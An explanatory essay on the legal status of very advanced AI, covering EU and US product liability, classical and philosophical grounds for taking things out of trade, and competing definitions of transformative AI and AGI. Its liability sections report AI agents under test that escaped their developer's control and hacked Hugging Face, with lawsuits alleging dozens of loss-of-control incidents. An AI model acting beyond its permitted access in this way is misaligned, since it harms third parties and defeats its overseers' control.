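# When transformative AI stops being a commercial product, and what legal status it should then have

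## What makes an AI system a commercial product

A commercial product is something a business may legally offer to customers under general rules on safety, liability and contract. Most artificial intelligence (AI) reaches users this way, as a subscription, a paid connection to a developer's computers or a feature in other software. Some legislators, developers and legal scholars think certain systems are too powerful to be sold under these general rules, or soon will be, and need a different legal status. A thing's legal status is the set of rules on who may own, buy, use, copy, stop or destroy it, and who is responsible for the harm it causes.

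Current law already treats the same model differently depending on how it is used. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by risk, and Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* lists examples of each class. A developer who builds a spam filter on a general-purpose model faces hardly any special rules. A hiring tool built on the same model is high-risk, and from December 2027 its developer will have duties of risk management, logging and human oversight. A tool that reads employees' emotions at work is generally banned. The Act also adds duties for general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computation, but their developers may still sell them.

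No law yet sets a level of power above which an AI system stops being an ordinary product. A 2026 draft bill by U.S. Senator Marsha Blackburn, the *Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos*, contains provisions that could serve as a basis for such a threshold. Under one title of the draft, every AI system is a "covered product" whose developer is liable for defects. Under another, the Department of Energy would draw up options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization", in case artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise. That second title does not authorize any official to rule that a particular system has reached this point, or specify what legal status the system would then have.

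Three questions need separate answers: what test determines when an AI system stops being a commercial product, who decides that a system has met it, and what legal status follows. Two governments could adopt the same test and still disagree about whether the developer, a regulator or a court should apply it. They could also agree that a system has met the test but disagree about whether the developer may keep it under licence or must hand it to the state. A threshold is a test that lawmakers fix in advance and that changes a system's legal treatment. A designation is an authorised body's decision that a particular system has met the threshold.

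Proposals for when AI stops being a commercial product rely on a few terms for very advanced AI. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Artificial superintelligence exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. AGI and artificial superintelligence are defined by capability, which could in principle be tested before release, whereas TAI is defined by its effect, so observers may recognise it only after society has begun to change.

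The choice of name for advanced AI has legal consequences. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, covers 101 definitions across 69 terms. It explains that a statutory definition sets both the reach of a law and the authority of the agency that enforces it, and that courts in many countries read a term by its ordinary meaning, which may differ from how experts use it. A poorly chosen definition can also become outdated quickly. In the 1990s, US export controls set a threshold for "high-performance computers" at 195 million theoretical operations per second, and officials had to revise it six times within a decade.

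### Models, weights and access

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data, whereas older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Training produces a set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and large enough computers can run the model.

A developer can hand over a model's weights, for example by publishing them. The recipient then runs the model on its own machines, and the developer loses most of its power to alter the model, watch its use or take it back. The developer can instead offer hosted access, where customers send requests over the internet to a model running on computers that belong to the developer or a cloud company, and receive only the answers. The developer can then change the model overnight, cut off a customer or shut down the whole service.

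A sale transfers ownership, so someone who buys a kettle may lend, resell or destroy it. A licence is permission to use something that still belongs to someone else, within limits the owner sets. Customers of the leading AI companies rarely buy a model. They hold a licence or a service contract, and people who download published weights usually do so under a licence too. A model can therefore be a commercial product although no object changes hands, which has caused trouble for a body of law that developed around physical goods.

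### Product liability in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, a company places an AI system or general-purpose model on the market when it first supplies the system or model in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. Research and testing before then fall mostly outside the Act. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, has almost the same wording. A company's free chatbot is therefore on the market. The directive exempts free and open-source software outside the course of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist's open-source program is not on the market.

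The directive settles an old dispute by including software in its definition of a product, along with electricity and raw materials. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), this includes cloud software but not e-books, media content or bare source code, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The definition does not mention model weights, so a court could treat them as software, because a computer runs them, or as information, because on their own they are a long list of numbers.

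Under the directive, the manufacturer is strictly liable, so it pays for harm even if no one was careless. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), the seller of an app is liable in the same way as a kettle manufacturer. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, deletes a customer's family photographs. She may sue because the destruction of private data counts as damage. She has to prove that the agent was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety a person may expect or the law requires, and that the defect caused her loss.

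The directive makes her claim easier to prove. Once she shows that it is plausible, the developer must disclose relevant evidence, and if it does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that her account is likely. The developer may rebut these presumptions, but it cannot use its terms of service to exclude liability. If the agent had instead wiped a company's customer records, the company would have no claim under the directive, which compensates only natural persons and does not cover data used professionally.

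Hosting a model prolongs the developer's responsibility for it. A product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026), so control of a hosted model lasts until the service ends. During that time, the manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that a defect arose after release if its software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update caused the defect. Courts must also consider a system's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective. A developer that has published its model's weights and cannot update the copies can more easily argue that its control has ended.

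Other parts of the directive suit very powerful systems less well. Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This could matter a good deal for models with abilities that their developers did not predict. Member states may depart from the defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), a survey that runs to August 2026, lists nine states that keep it in their laws or bills, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland's draft leaves it out. The directive also covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not purely professional, and loss of private data. It does not cover mass unemployment or a disrupted market, although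 the term "transformative" refers to effects on that scale.

A system that never reaches customers may fall outside the directive altogether. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. But in-house use may still be covered, because "putting into service" includes a first use in the Union in the course of business, and the definition of a manufacturer includes those who develop a product for their own use. A test in a laboratory outside the Union is harder to fit within these definitions.

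*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate over harm during testing and before commercial deployment. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but later withdrew it, and members of the European Parliament now disagree about whether to revive such rules. One Green member drew a comparison with ordinary goods, saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

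European law also has a precedent for excluding dangerous things from the general product liability rules. The European Union's product liability directive does not apply to damage from nuclear accidents where international conventions cover the liability. Freeman and colleagues note that Germany's draft law similarly left certain medicines to a separate liability regime.

The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A May 2026 correction changed the date from 9 December. Each of the 27 member states must write the rules into its own law, and most were late. The law firm Reed Smith, in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), counted three states that had finished by late summer (Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, according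 to the law firm A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), so at least four states had finished by early December.

*Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), from the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, gives a lower figure, listing only Hungary and Croatia as complete, but it seems to rest on older information, since Lithuania's parliament had passed its law in June. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill on 19 November that would take effect on 1 January 2027, after the deadline (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). On 4 December Matheson knew of no published Irish draft, and Januschewsky found no government bill before the Austrian parliament.

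These delays matter because a directive does not apply directly in the member states. Until a state implements it, courts there rely mainly on the old national rules, so customers in Budapest and Dublin may have different rights over the same model. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive, so the old and new rules will both apply for years. Some governments are also adding their own rules. An Italian decree in force since 30 September 2026 gives people harmed by an AI system a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against liability insurers, Mondaq reports. In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI as products under strict liability. Legal 500 expects the Commission's final report in late 2027.

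### Product liability in the United States

American product liability is mainly state law, which has traditionally treated products as physical things. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that many courts follow, defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption, though other things can qualify by analogy. Software on a disc fit this definition poorly, and hosted software fits it even less well, so defendants have argued that they supply a service or speech, to which strict liability does not apply.

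*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested that argument on a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI app, along with Google, after her fourteen-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal district judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. She was ruling on the defendants' motions to dismiss, a stage at which a court has heard no evidence and assumes that the claimant's allegations are true. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas and expressions in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. The ruling shows that one court was able to apply the product label to a hosted model, but it does not bind other courts.

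Congress could settle by statute whether an AI system is a product. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill to do so, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025, and Title VII of the Blackburn draft has the same name. Under that draft, any AI system is a product, however the customer gets access to it. A developer would be liable on four grounds: careless design, careless failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and sale in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. Only the last is strict liability, which applies even if the developer "exercised all possible care".

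A claimant who challenges a product's design normally has to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. That is hard for an outsider to show when the model was very expensive to train. But the draft counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a product's design, so a developer could hardly argue that a surprising ability was not part of the design.

The draft differs from the European rules in ways that matter for powerful systems. It recognises more kinds of harm, including financial and reputational injury and severe distortion of a person's behaviour. It assesses whether a product was defective at the time of sale or distribution, which is hard to pin down for a hosted model that changes from month to month. The European test applies for as long as the manufacturer controls the product. Both sets of rules stop developers from using contract terms to escape liability,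 though the American wording forbids only unreasonable limits. The draft would override state law only where the two conflict. It has no legal force, and its printed text still has blanks for the bill number and the committee.

### What product status brings

Liability is only part of what follows when the law classes a system as a product. General rules of property, contract and insolvency attach to it as well, and a new legal status could change any of the following:

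- Free resale or licensing. The owner of a product needs no permission to sell it, and the owner of a copy can usually sell that copy on. Software companies avoid resale by granting licences, and hosted access gives the customer nothing to resell, but the developer itself may license its model to almost anyone. Under a controlled status, each transfer of the weights could need official consent.
- A right to buy on the offered terms. Once a seller has accepted a customer, the contract binds both. Sellers may turn people away, within the limits of discrimination and competition law, but they need no approval to say yes. A new status could confine use to approved persons or purposes.
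- Warranties. A seller answers for its promises about the product, and sales law often adds an unspoken one, that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. American sellers can frequently disclaim that addition, while European consumer law leaves much less room to do so. A government that held a system as public property would not owe such promises unless a statute created them.
- Liability for defects. People whom a defective product has injured can claim without proving carelessness, in the European Union and in much of the United States. If a system ceased to be a product, they would lose that claim unless the new status supplied another, as the nuclear conventions do for reactor accidents.
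- Transfer in a merger or bankruptcy. Weights, licences and customer contracts are assets. In a merger they generally pass to the surviving company, and when a developer fails, a trustee can sell them to pay its creditors. Export controls and reviews of foreign investment may block a particular buyer, but the ordinary rule is that the asset goes to whoever pays most. Lawmakers who took a system out of ordinary trade would have to decide whether its weights could go to auction at all, and who would keep them secure while the court looked for a new owner.

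## Reasons for taking a thing out of ordinary trade

Lawmakers have long kept certain things off the market or limited who may deal in them. Most countries ban the sale of human organs but let people donate them. They usually let only licensed dealers sell explosives, and they confine plutonium to government-authorised organisations. People who argue for restricting trade in advanced AI draw on all of these cases, and the rules that follow from their arguments depend on which case they use.

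### Things that people may not sell

The oldest legal category of things excluded from trade is the Roman *res extra commercium*, or "thing outside commerce". The jurist Paulus states the rule in the Digest, a sixth-century collection of Roman legal writing. In Scott's translation, *The Digest or Pandects* (1932), he says there can be no sale of things that natural law, the law of nations or the customs of the state "have removed from commerce". The rule covered temples, tombs, free people and public places such as the Campus Martius in Rome, and a contract to buy one was generally void. The Ames Foundation's outline of Gaius's legal textbook adds city walls and gates. *Res in Commercio and Res Extra Commercium* (2015) discusses a modern scholar, Nicosia, who doubts that the Roman jurists ever completely divided things into those inside and those outside commerce.

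In *Market-Inalienability*, the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin (1987) calls a thing market-inalienable if people may not sell it but may transfer it in other ways, such as by gift. Human organs are an example, as is blood in some countries. She argues for banning the sale of some things because they are so much a part of a person that treating them as interchangeable with money gives people a worse idea of what a human life is. She does not want to abolish markets, and she accepts that in an unequal world a limited market may sometimes be better than none.

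Radin's concern applies more to kidneys than to plutonium. Krawiec (2009) separates the possible grounds for restricting trade. Lawmakers ban some trade because it harms society. They forbid people to part with other things, such as the vote, because these are closely tied to a person's rights and duties as a member of the community. They allow a third group of things to be given away but not sold. Banning only the sale of dangerous AI would achieve little, because a model is no safer when it is given away, and developers already give away some model weights.

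The philosopher Debra Satz looks at what a particular market does to people. Satz (2010), in *Noxious Markets*, proposes four tests for a harmful market:

- It causes extreme harm to individuals, for example by leaving them destitute.
- It causes extreme harm to society, by undermining people's ability to deal with one another as equals.
- Some of those it affects know too little about the deal, or have no say in it.
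- One side is so vulnerable that it would accept almost any terms.

A high score on even one of Satz's tests can make a market noxious. Her example is the diamond trade that funds civil wars, in which thousands of people who had no part in the sale die, even though buyer and seller may both be content. A market in powerful AI could score high on the same tests, since the victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic have rarely agreed to the risk. Satz does not conclude that governments should ban every noxious market, and her tests do not determine what should replace one.

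### Harm greater than the seller could pay

A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent that harm, but it cannot lose more than it owns. If an AI system could cause far more harm than its developer could pay for, liability gives the developer too little reason to be careful, and the general rules for products do not control the risk.

The economist Steven Shavell made this argument in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), long before it was applied to AI. A party is "judgment proof" if it cannot pay in full what a court orders. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Shavell also describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets that may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the utility's own expected penalty is much smaller.

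The same calculation works for an AI developer. The figures here are illustrative and are not estimates of any real risk. A developer worth $500 billion runs a system that has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion in harm:

- Expected harm to society: 0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion a year.
- Expected loss to the developer: at most 0.001 × $500 billion = $0.5 billion a year.

The developer bears a twentieth of the expected harm. Its share would stay at $0.5 billion even if the possible harm were $100 trillion.

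This gap affects whether the developer runs the system. If the system brings in $2 billion a year, the developer profits from running it, although the expected harm is five times that income. The gap also affects how much the developer spends on safety. In Shavell's model, x is the cost of care, p(x) the probability of an accident, L the harm and y the injurer's assets. The best outcome for society minimises x + p(x)L, which means spending on care until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected harm. A risk-neutral developer minimises x + p(x)y, so it stops when the last dollar reduces its own expected loss by one dollar. In the example L is twenty times y, so at that point another dollar of care would still prevent about twenty dollars of expected harm.

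These results assume strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes proper care pays nothing, which gives it a stronger reason to meet the required standard. But if the risk without precautions is 0.1%, a developer that considers only its own costs would meet the standard only if that cost less than about $0.5 billion a year.

Insurance does not close the gap by itself. Full cover at a fair price would cost $10 billion a year, and the developer would have little reason to buy it, because 95% of the premium would pay for losses it would never have borne. If a government made insurance compulsory, the developer would face the whole expected loss when deciding whether to run the system. However, Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that compulsory insurance weakens the incentive to take care if insurers cannot observe how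 careful their customers are. This would be a serious problem for AI, because outsiders see little of a developer's internal testing. Insurers also have limited assets, and few could pay out trillions. A minimum asset requirement would instead exclude firms that could cover the expected loss but not the worst case. If set at $10 trillion, it would probably exclude every developer and work as a ban.

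On this argument, whether a system should be treated as an ordinary product depends on the size of the possible harm compared with the owner's assets. A developer worth $500 billion could pay for a $400 billion accident in full, but a start-up with the same model could not, so the same system might be an ordinary product only when the larger company owns it. The argument supports treating the developer as a licensed private business, with compulsory insurance and safety rules that it must meet before it operates. It supports public ownership only if no private arrangement can cover the loss.

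### Use as a weapon

Governments restrict who may buy explosives because a buyer could kill many people with them, and a seller cannot reliably tell which buyers would. An AI system that could break into power grids or help someone make a deadly virus would give its users a similar ability. If developers cannot reliably identify the dangerous users either, then by the same reasoning they should not be free to choose their own customers.

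Most such systems would also have peaceful uses, and Roman jurists faced a similar problem with poison. In the Digest, Gaius discussed authorities who held that no contract to buy deadly poison was valid. He agreed about poisons that stay harmful in any mixture, but not about substances that lose their harmful nature when mixed and become antidotes or other medicines. A developer might similarly argue that a hosted model with effective safeguards is closer to the medicine. The argument is weaker for published weights, because a recipient may be able to train the safeguards away.

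An essay in the magazine Persuasion argues that controls could block AI's benefits. It acknowledges that AI could help someone design contagious viruses, but says that this risk exists without AI and that the same systems could speed up work on vaccines. This is a good reason not to ban the systems outright, but a much weaker reason to let everyone buy them, since a vaccine laboratory could apply for access as an approved user.

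Under the weapon argument, an AI system should leave ordinary trade if the version customers receive would substantially help someone cause mass harm. It would then have the legal status of a controlled weapon or dangerous material, with approval required for each class of buyer and purpose. The developer's wealth is irrelevant to this argument but matters a great deal to Shavell's.

### No way to recall it

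Ordinary product law relies on being able to correct problems after a product is sold. A manufacturer can recall a faulty car, and a court can order a shop to stop selling it. But a developer cannot recall model weights that strangers have copied. An AI agent that escapes its owner's control poses a related problem, although the owner may still be able to stop it if it depends on the owner's computers. Where the usual remedies may fail, controls have to apply before release or escape.

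In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An independent investigation put their number at roughly 700 (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

Restrictions that began only at sale would miss a test in which agents could reach outside computers, so they would have to begin before the first step that the developer cannot undo. For agents, that step may be the test itself. For weights, which can be copied, it is publication or transfer to someone else. Under the resulting legal status, a form of custody, the developer could keep the system and perhaps sell hosted access, but it would have to guard the weights and get permission before passing them on. If no developer could contain a system even during training, the same argument would support prohibiting it.

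Satz (2023) observes in *Democracy & “Noxious” Markets* that almost every country bans the sale of kidneys, yet an illegal trade thrives. If a ban on selling model weights came after copies were in circulation, it would be harder to enforce than the ban on kidney sales, because anyone who bought a copy could make and sell more.

### Power on the scale of a state

Private ownership is compatible with democratic government as long as owners remain subject to courts, taxes and elections. A company whose AI did the work of millions of skilled people, including research, persuasion and cyber operations, might become strong enough to resist all three. Selling the system would only transfer that strength to whoever paid most. If these premises are right, no private party should own such a system outright.

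Votes are the closest existing example. A voter who does not care about an election could sell their vote to someone who does, and both would be better off by their own judgment. Satz argues that democracies forbid this trade anyway because it undermines the rule of one person, one vote. She also says that markets affecting national defence need special attention. In 2009, she notes, the United States had more private military contractors than troops in Afghanistan, so governments have already bought a good deal of military force on the market.

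This argument would apply even to a perfectly safe system that obeyed its owner. Where the line falls depends on the system's effects, as in the definition of TAI, and on how many others have something similar. A model that would give a company an overwhelming lead if no one else had one might give it no unusual power if ten rivals had equally good models. Testing the model in isolation therefore cannot show whether it gives its owner such power, and by the time the power is visible, it may be too late to take it away.

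Public property is the obvious status here, and it can leave room for private business, as it did under Roman law. Bankers in Rome had shops on public land, and a banker who sold his shop sold only the right to use it, since the ground remained public. A state could likewise own an AI system and let companies sell services based on it. But that would give control of the system to a government that already commands an army and a police force. People who fear concentrated power more than private power may therefore prefer divided or international control.

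### Interests of its own

Few people now think that anyone may own a person. Radin argues that someone cannot exercise free will for herself while being "a manipulable object of monetizable value for others". She is writing about human beings. If some AI systems also have interests that matter morally, selling, copying or deleting them might wrong them in a similar way, and ordinary ownership would be the wrong status. Whether any system has such interests is part of the debate over legal personhood.

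Under the Digest, nobody could knowingly buy a free man, but the law recognised the purchase if the buyer did not know he was free, "because a freeman is not easily distinguished from a slave". This is an awkward precedent for AI, since a buyer could plead the same ignorance of a system's status, perhaps for a long time.

The line in this case would depend on what the system is like, for instance whether it can suffer, so a modest system could cross it while a far more capable one did not. A system that crossed it might receive legal personhood or a lesser status that protects it from certain treatment. This can conflict with the other arguments, because a rule that lets officials delete a system on suspicion that it is dangerous is hard to combine with a right not to be deleted.

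### Whether laws on conduct are enough

Many critics reject any special status. Sam Raus, writing on the conservative site Townhall, argues that if an AI system commits fraud or hacks a network, "the answer is to enforce the laws on the books", with narrow amendments where those laws fall short. On this view the danger lies in what people and systems do, so lawmakers should not regulate how intelligent a system is. Raus adds that artificial superintelligence has no agreed definition and that an American ban would not bind China. Those who think AGI is not a milestone have a further reason to reject a special status, because they see no point at which it could begin.

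The approach has advantages. Courts know how to decide whether someone broke into a computer, and a law against hacking leaves the many harmless uses of a model alone. Existing law may also reach a developer whose agents act without instructions, and claimants are trying to show this. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the group's argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". Infobae's *Una ONG demandó a OpenAI por dejar que sus agentes de IA* (2026) reports that specialists told CNBC it was the first public case of its kind.

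The group may have trouble showing that it is the right claimant, because Hugging Face is not a party and the harm the group claims is the staff time it spent explaining the incident to regulators and the public. Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI called the incident serious but the suit "completely without merit".

California's attorney general filed a second suit on 16 November, alleging a public nuisance and unfair competition. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state wants a court order against OpenAI and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times and had made 27 of those incidents public (SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh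 mạng* gives the same figures, citing NBC News). No court has yet tested these allegations. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties for both defendants would total $400,000. It might count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but the court order would probably matter more to OpenAI than the money.

The main reply to Raus is that liability comes too late for irreversible harm. Damages can pay for a rebuilt server, but they cannot bring back the dead or retrieve weights that thousands of people have copied. Liability could still deter developers, but, as Shavell argues, the deterrent becomes weak once the possible harm exceeds the developer's assets. Court orders can prevent a repeat, but a claimant usually needs an incident or clear evidence of a threat to get one. Criminal law deters somewhat better, since managers may fear prison even when the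 company has no more money to lose, but it is less useful against an accident that nobody in the company foresaw.

Governments do not rely on liability alone to control other dangerous goods. They license explosives dealers even though murder is a crime everywhere. The *Persuasion* essay opposes a ban on artificial superintelligence, but it also goes beyond punishing bad conduct, because it calls for independent experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems.

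The risk of irreversible harm justifies checks before a developer tests or releases certain AI systems. Such checks are compatible with ordinary trade. An airliner needs a safety certificate before it may carry passengers, and manufacturers still sell airliners as commercial products. Some people who cite the risk also want to take these AI systems from their owners or ban their sale. That requires a further argument, either that no private owner could contain the systems or that no private owner should have so much power.

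## Competing definitions and stages of transformative AI and AGI

A law that takes some AI systems out of ordinary trade has to specify which ones. Researchers and companies have proposed many definitions of transformative AI and AGI that lawmakers could borrow. Some are based on how much a system changes society, others on how much paid work it can do or how well it performs on ability tests. A system can meet some of these definitions without meeting the others.

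### Change on the scale of the industrial revolution

Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined TAI for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving. In his short definition, TAI is AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He thought this left a lot to judgment, so he added a detailed definition. Under it, a system counts if it meets at least one of these conditions:

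- It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that later gets wide credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, without help and at roughly the cost of human labour.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon.

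A system could therefore be transformative while lacking many human abilities. One that did nothing except speed up science might qualify.

Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, says that most people who read the short definition imagine too small a change. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and they changed much more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death or the two world wars. People often predict that AI will bring a "fourth industrial revolution", but they usually mean something far smaller than the original.

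*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) finds the existing definitions of transformative AI ambiguous and proposes three levels. Every level requires the potential for practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try.

- Narrowly transformative AI could cause such change mainly in one domain, as nuclear weapons did in warfare.
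- Transformative AI could cause change "broad enough to impact most important aspects of life and society", as electricity did. One sign would be a rise in productivity across the economy.
- Radically transformative AI could also bring "radical changes to the metrics used to measure human progress and well-being", or reverse trends that people had thought irreversible. The agricultural and industrial revolutions are the historical equivalents.

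Only the radical level matches Karnofsky's TAI. A statute that used "transformative AI" without defining it could apply to any system as important as electricity, or only to something much rarer.

### Effects that appear after sale

Regulators cannot use Karnofsky's short definition to decide in advance whether an AI system may be sold, because it depends on the system changing society. That happens only once many people and companies use the system, and most of them get it by buying access. A regulator that waited for the change would be deciding after the sales had taken place, and blocking sales in advance would keep it from ever seeing the effects that were supposed to justify the block.

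The delay could be long. Electricity took decades to spread through the economy. The outcome may also become hard to change well before anyone can measure it. Muehlhauser distinguishes the time when AI's impact is more or less "locked in" from the time when it has fully happened. A government that wanted to influence the outcome would then have to act while income and health figures still looked normal.

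A regulator might also not know which system to designate. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that any single technology has ever caused a change as large as the industrial revolution. Such changes seem to come from clusters of technologies. If several companies' models, along with robots and better chips, transformed the economy together, no single model would meet a definition that requires it to have caused the transformation.

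Lawmakers could define transformative AI by its potential effects, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone do in all three levels. But both researchers accept that nobody can be certain in advance how much a type of AI will change society, so an official would be ruling on a forecast. Karnofsky's condition about jobs is easier to apply early because it concerns what a system can do, which a developer could test in private. His condition about scientists still depends partly on how people later judge the technology the AI developed.

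### The ability to do paid work

The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of the company's principles. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, quotes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system has to be good at paid work and able to do it largely by itself.

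The wording of OpenAI's Charter leaves open which humans the system must outperform, and whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages. It also does not exclude physical work. Suppose office work earned 45% of all wages. A system that beat people at all office work and no physical work would fail a test based on total wages but pass one that ignored physical work. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, suspect that OpenAI did not mean to include physical work, because it closed its robotics research division in 2021. They also note that a system may be capable of valuable work but create no economic value, because laws or customs keep people from using it. If the Charter counts only value that a system has already produced, it has the same timing problem as TAI.

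METR lists two other economic definitions that depend even more on results. One, proposed by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, requires 10% annual growth in world output. The other, from a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, requires $100 billion in profits. METR itself uses AGI to mean AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months.

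*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes a hiring test preferred by Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. An AI agent passes if an employer hires it for a job without learning that it is an AI. Mann would say that TAI has arrived once AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. His definition does not require an industrial revolution. A regulator could run the test before an AI goes on general sale, but would need employers who agreed to be deceived.

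### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues, who work at the AI company Google DeepMind, prefer a series of stages to a single finishing line. They rate a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it can do that well. Generality is either narrow or general. Above "No AI", performance has five levels:

1. Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
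2. Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
3. Expert: at least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
4. Virtuoso: at least as good as the 99th percentile.
5. Superhuman: better than everyone.

"Skilled" means the comparison includes only people who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing leaves out adults who cannot write English. A general system's level is the highest one whose standard it meets on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. In 2023 the paper rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI because it wrote short essays competently but was weaker at mathematics and factual accuracy. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was already a Superhuman narrow system.

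According to Morris and colleagues, many earlier definitions of AGI correspond roughly to their "Competent AGI" level, while the definition in OpenAI's Charter is closer to "Virtuoso AGI". Two companies could therefore both promise "AGI" when one means a system that matches the median skilled worker and the other means one that matches the top 1%.

The paper avoids the timing problem by defining AGI by what a system can do, whether or not anyone has released it, so a laboratory demonstration would be enough. But Morris and colleagues do not provide the test. They leave open which tasks it should include and what share of them a system must pass, though they expect that share to be very high but below 100%. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the levels with a list of human cognitive abilities to test, and finds that existing benchmarks still lack robust comparisons with people.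 In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) offer a different scale with five degrees of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that DeepMind's scale allows only two.

DeepMind uses a separate scale for autonomy. At level 0, people work without AI. At higher levels, AI is a tool for small parts of a task (level 1), a consultant that does substantial work when asked (level 2), an equal collaborator (level 3), an expert that leads the work with human guidance (level 4) and a fully autonomous agent (level 5). Greater ability makes higher autonomy possible, but the developer decides how much to allow. A company could sell a very capable model as a consultant and keep the agent version for itself, and a law based only on ability would treat the two versions alike.

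### A score for ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least equals "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and proposes a score to measure it. The score is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model that divides human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones, and uses tests adapted from those psychologists give to people. Ten abilities count for 10% each, and a total of 100% means AGI.

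| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, society and culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information during a task | 2% | 4% |
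| Long-term memory storage | Learning new information and keeping it | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Understanding and producing speech and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

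Each ability has smaller parts. General knowledge, for instance, consists of five subjects worth 2% each. The paper describes the tasks but supplies no fixed set of questions, so people have to assess each system by hand. The lack of fixed questions makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but two assessors could give the same system different scores.

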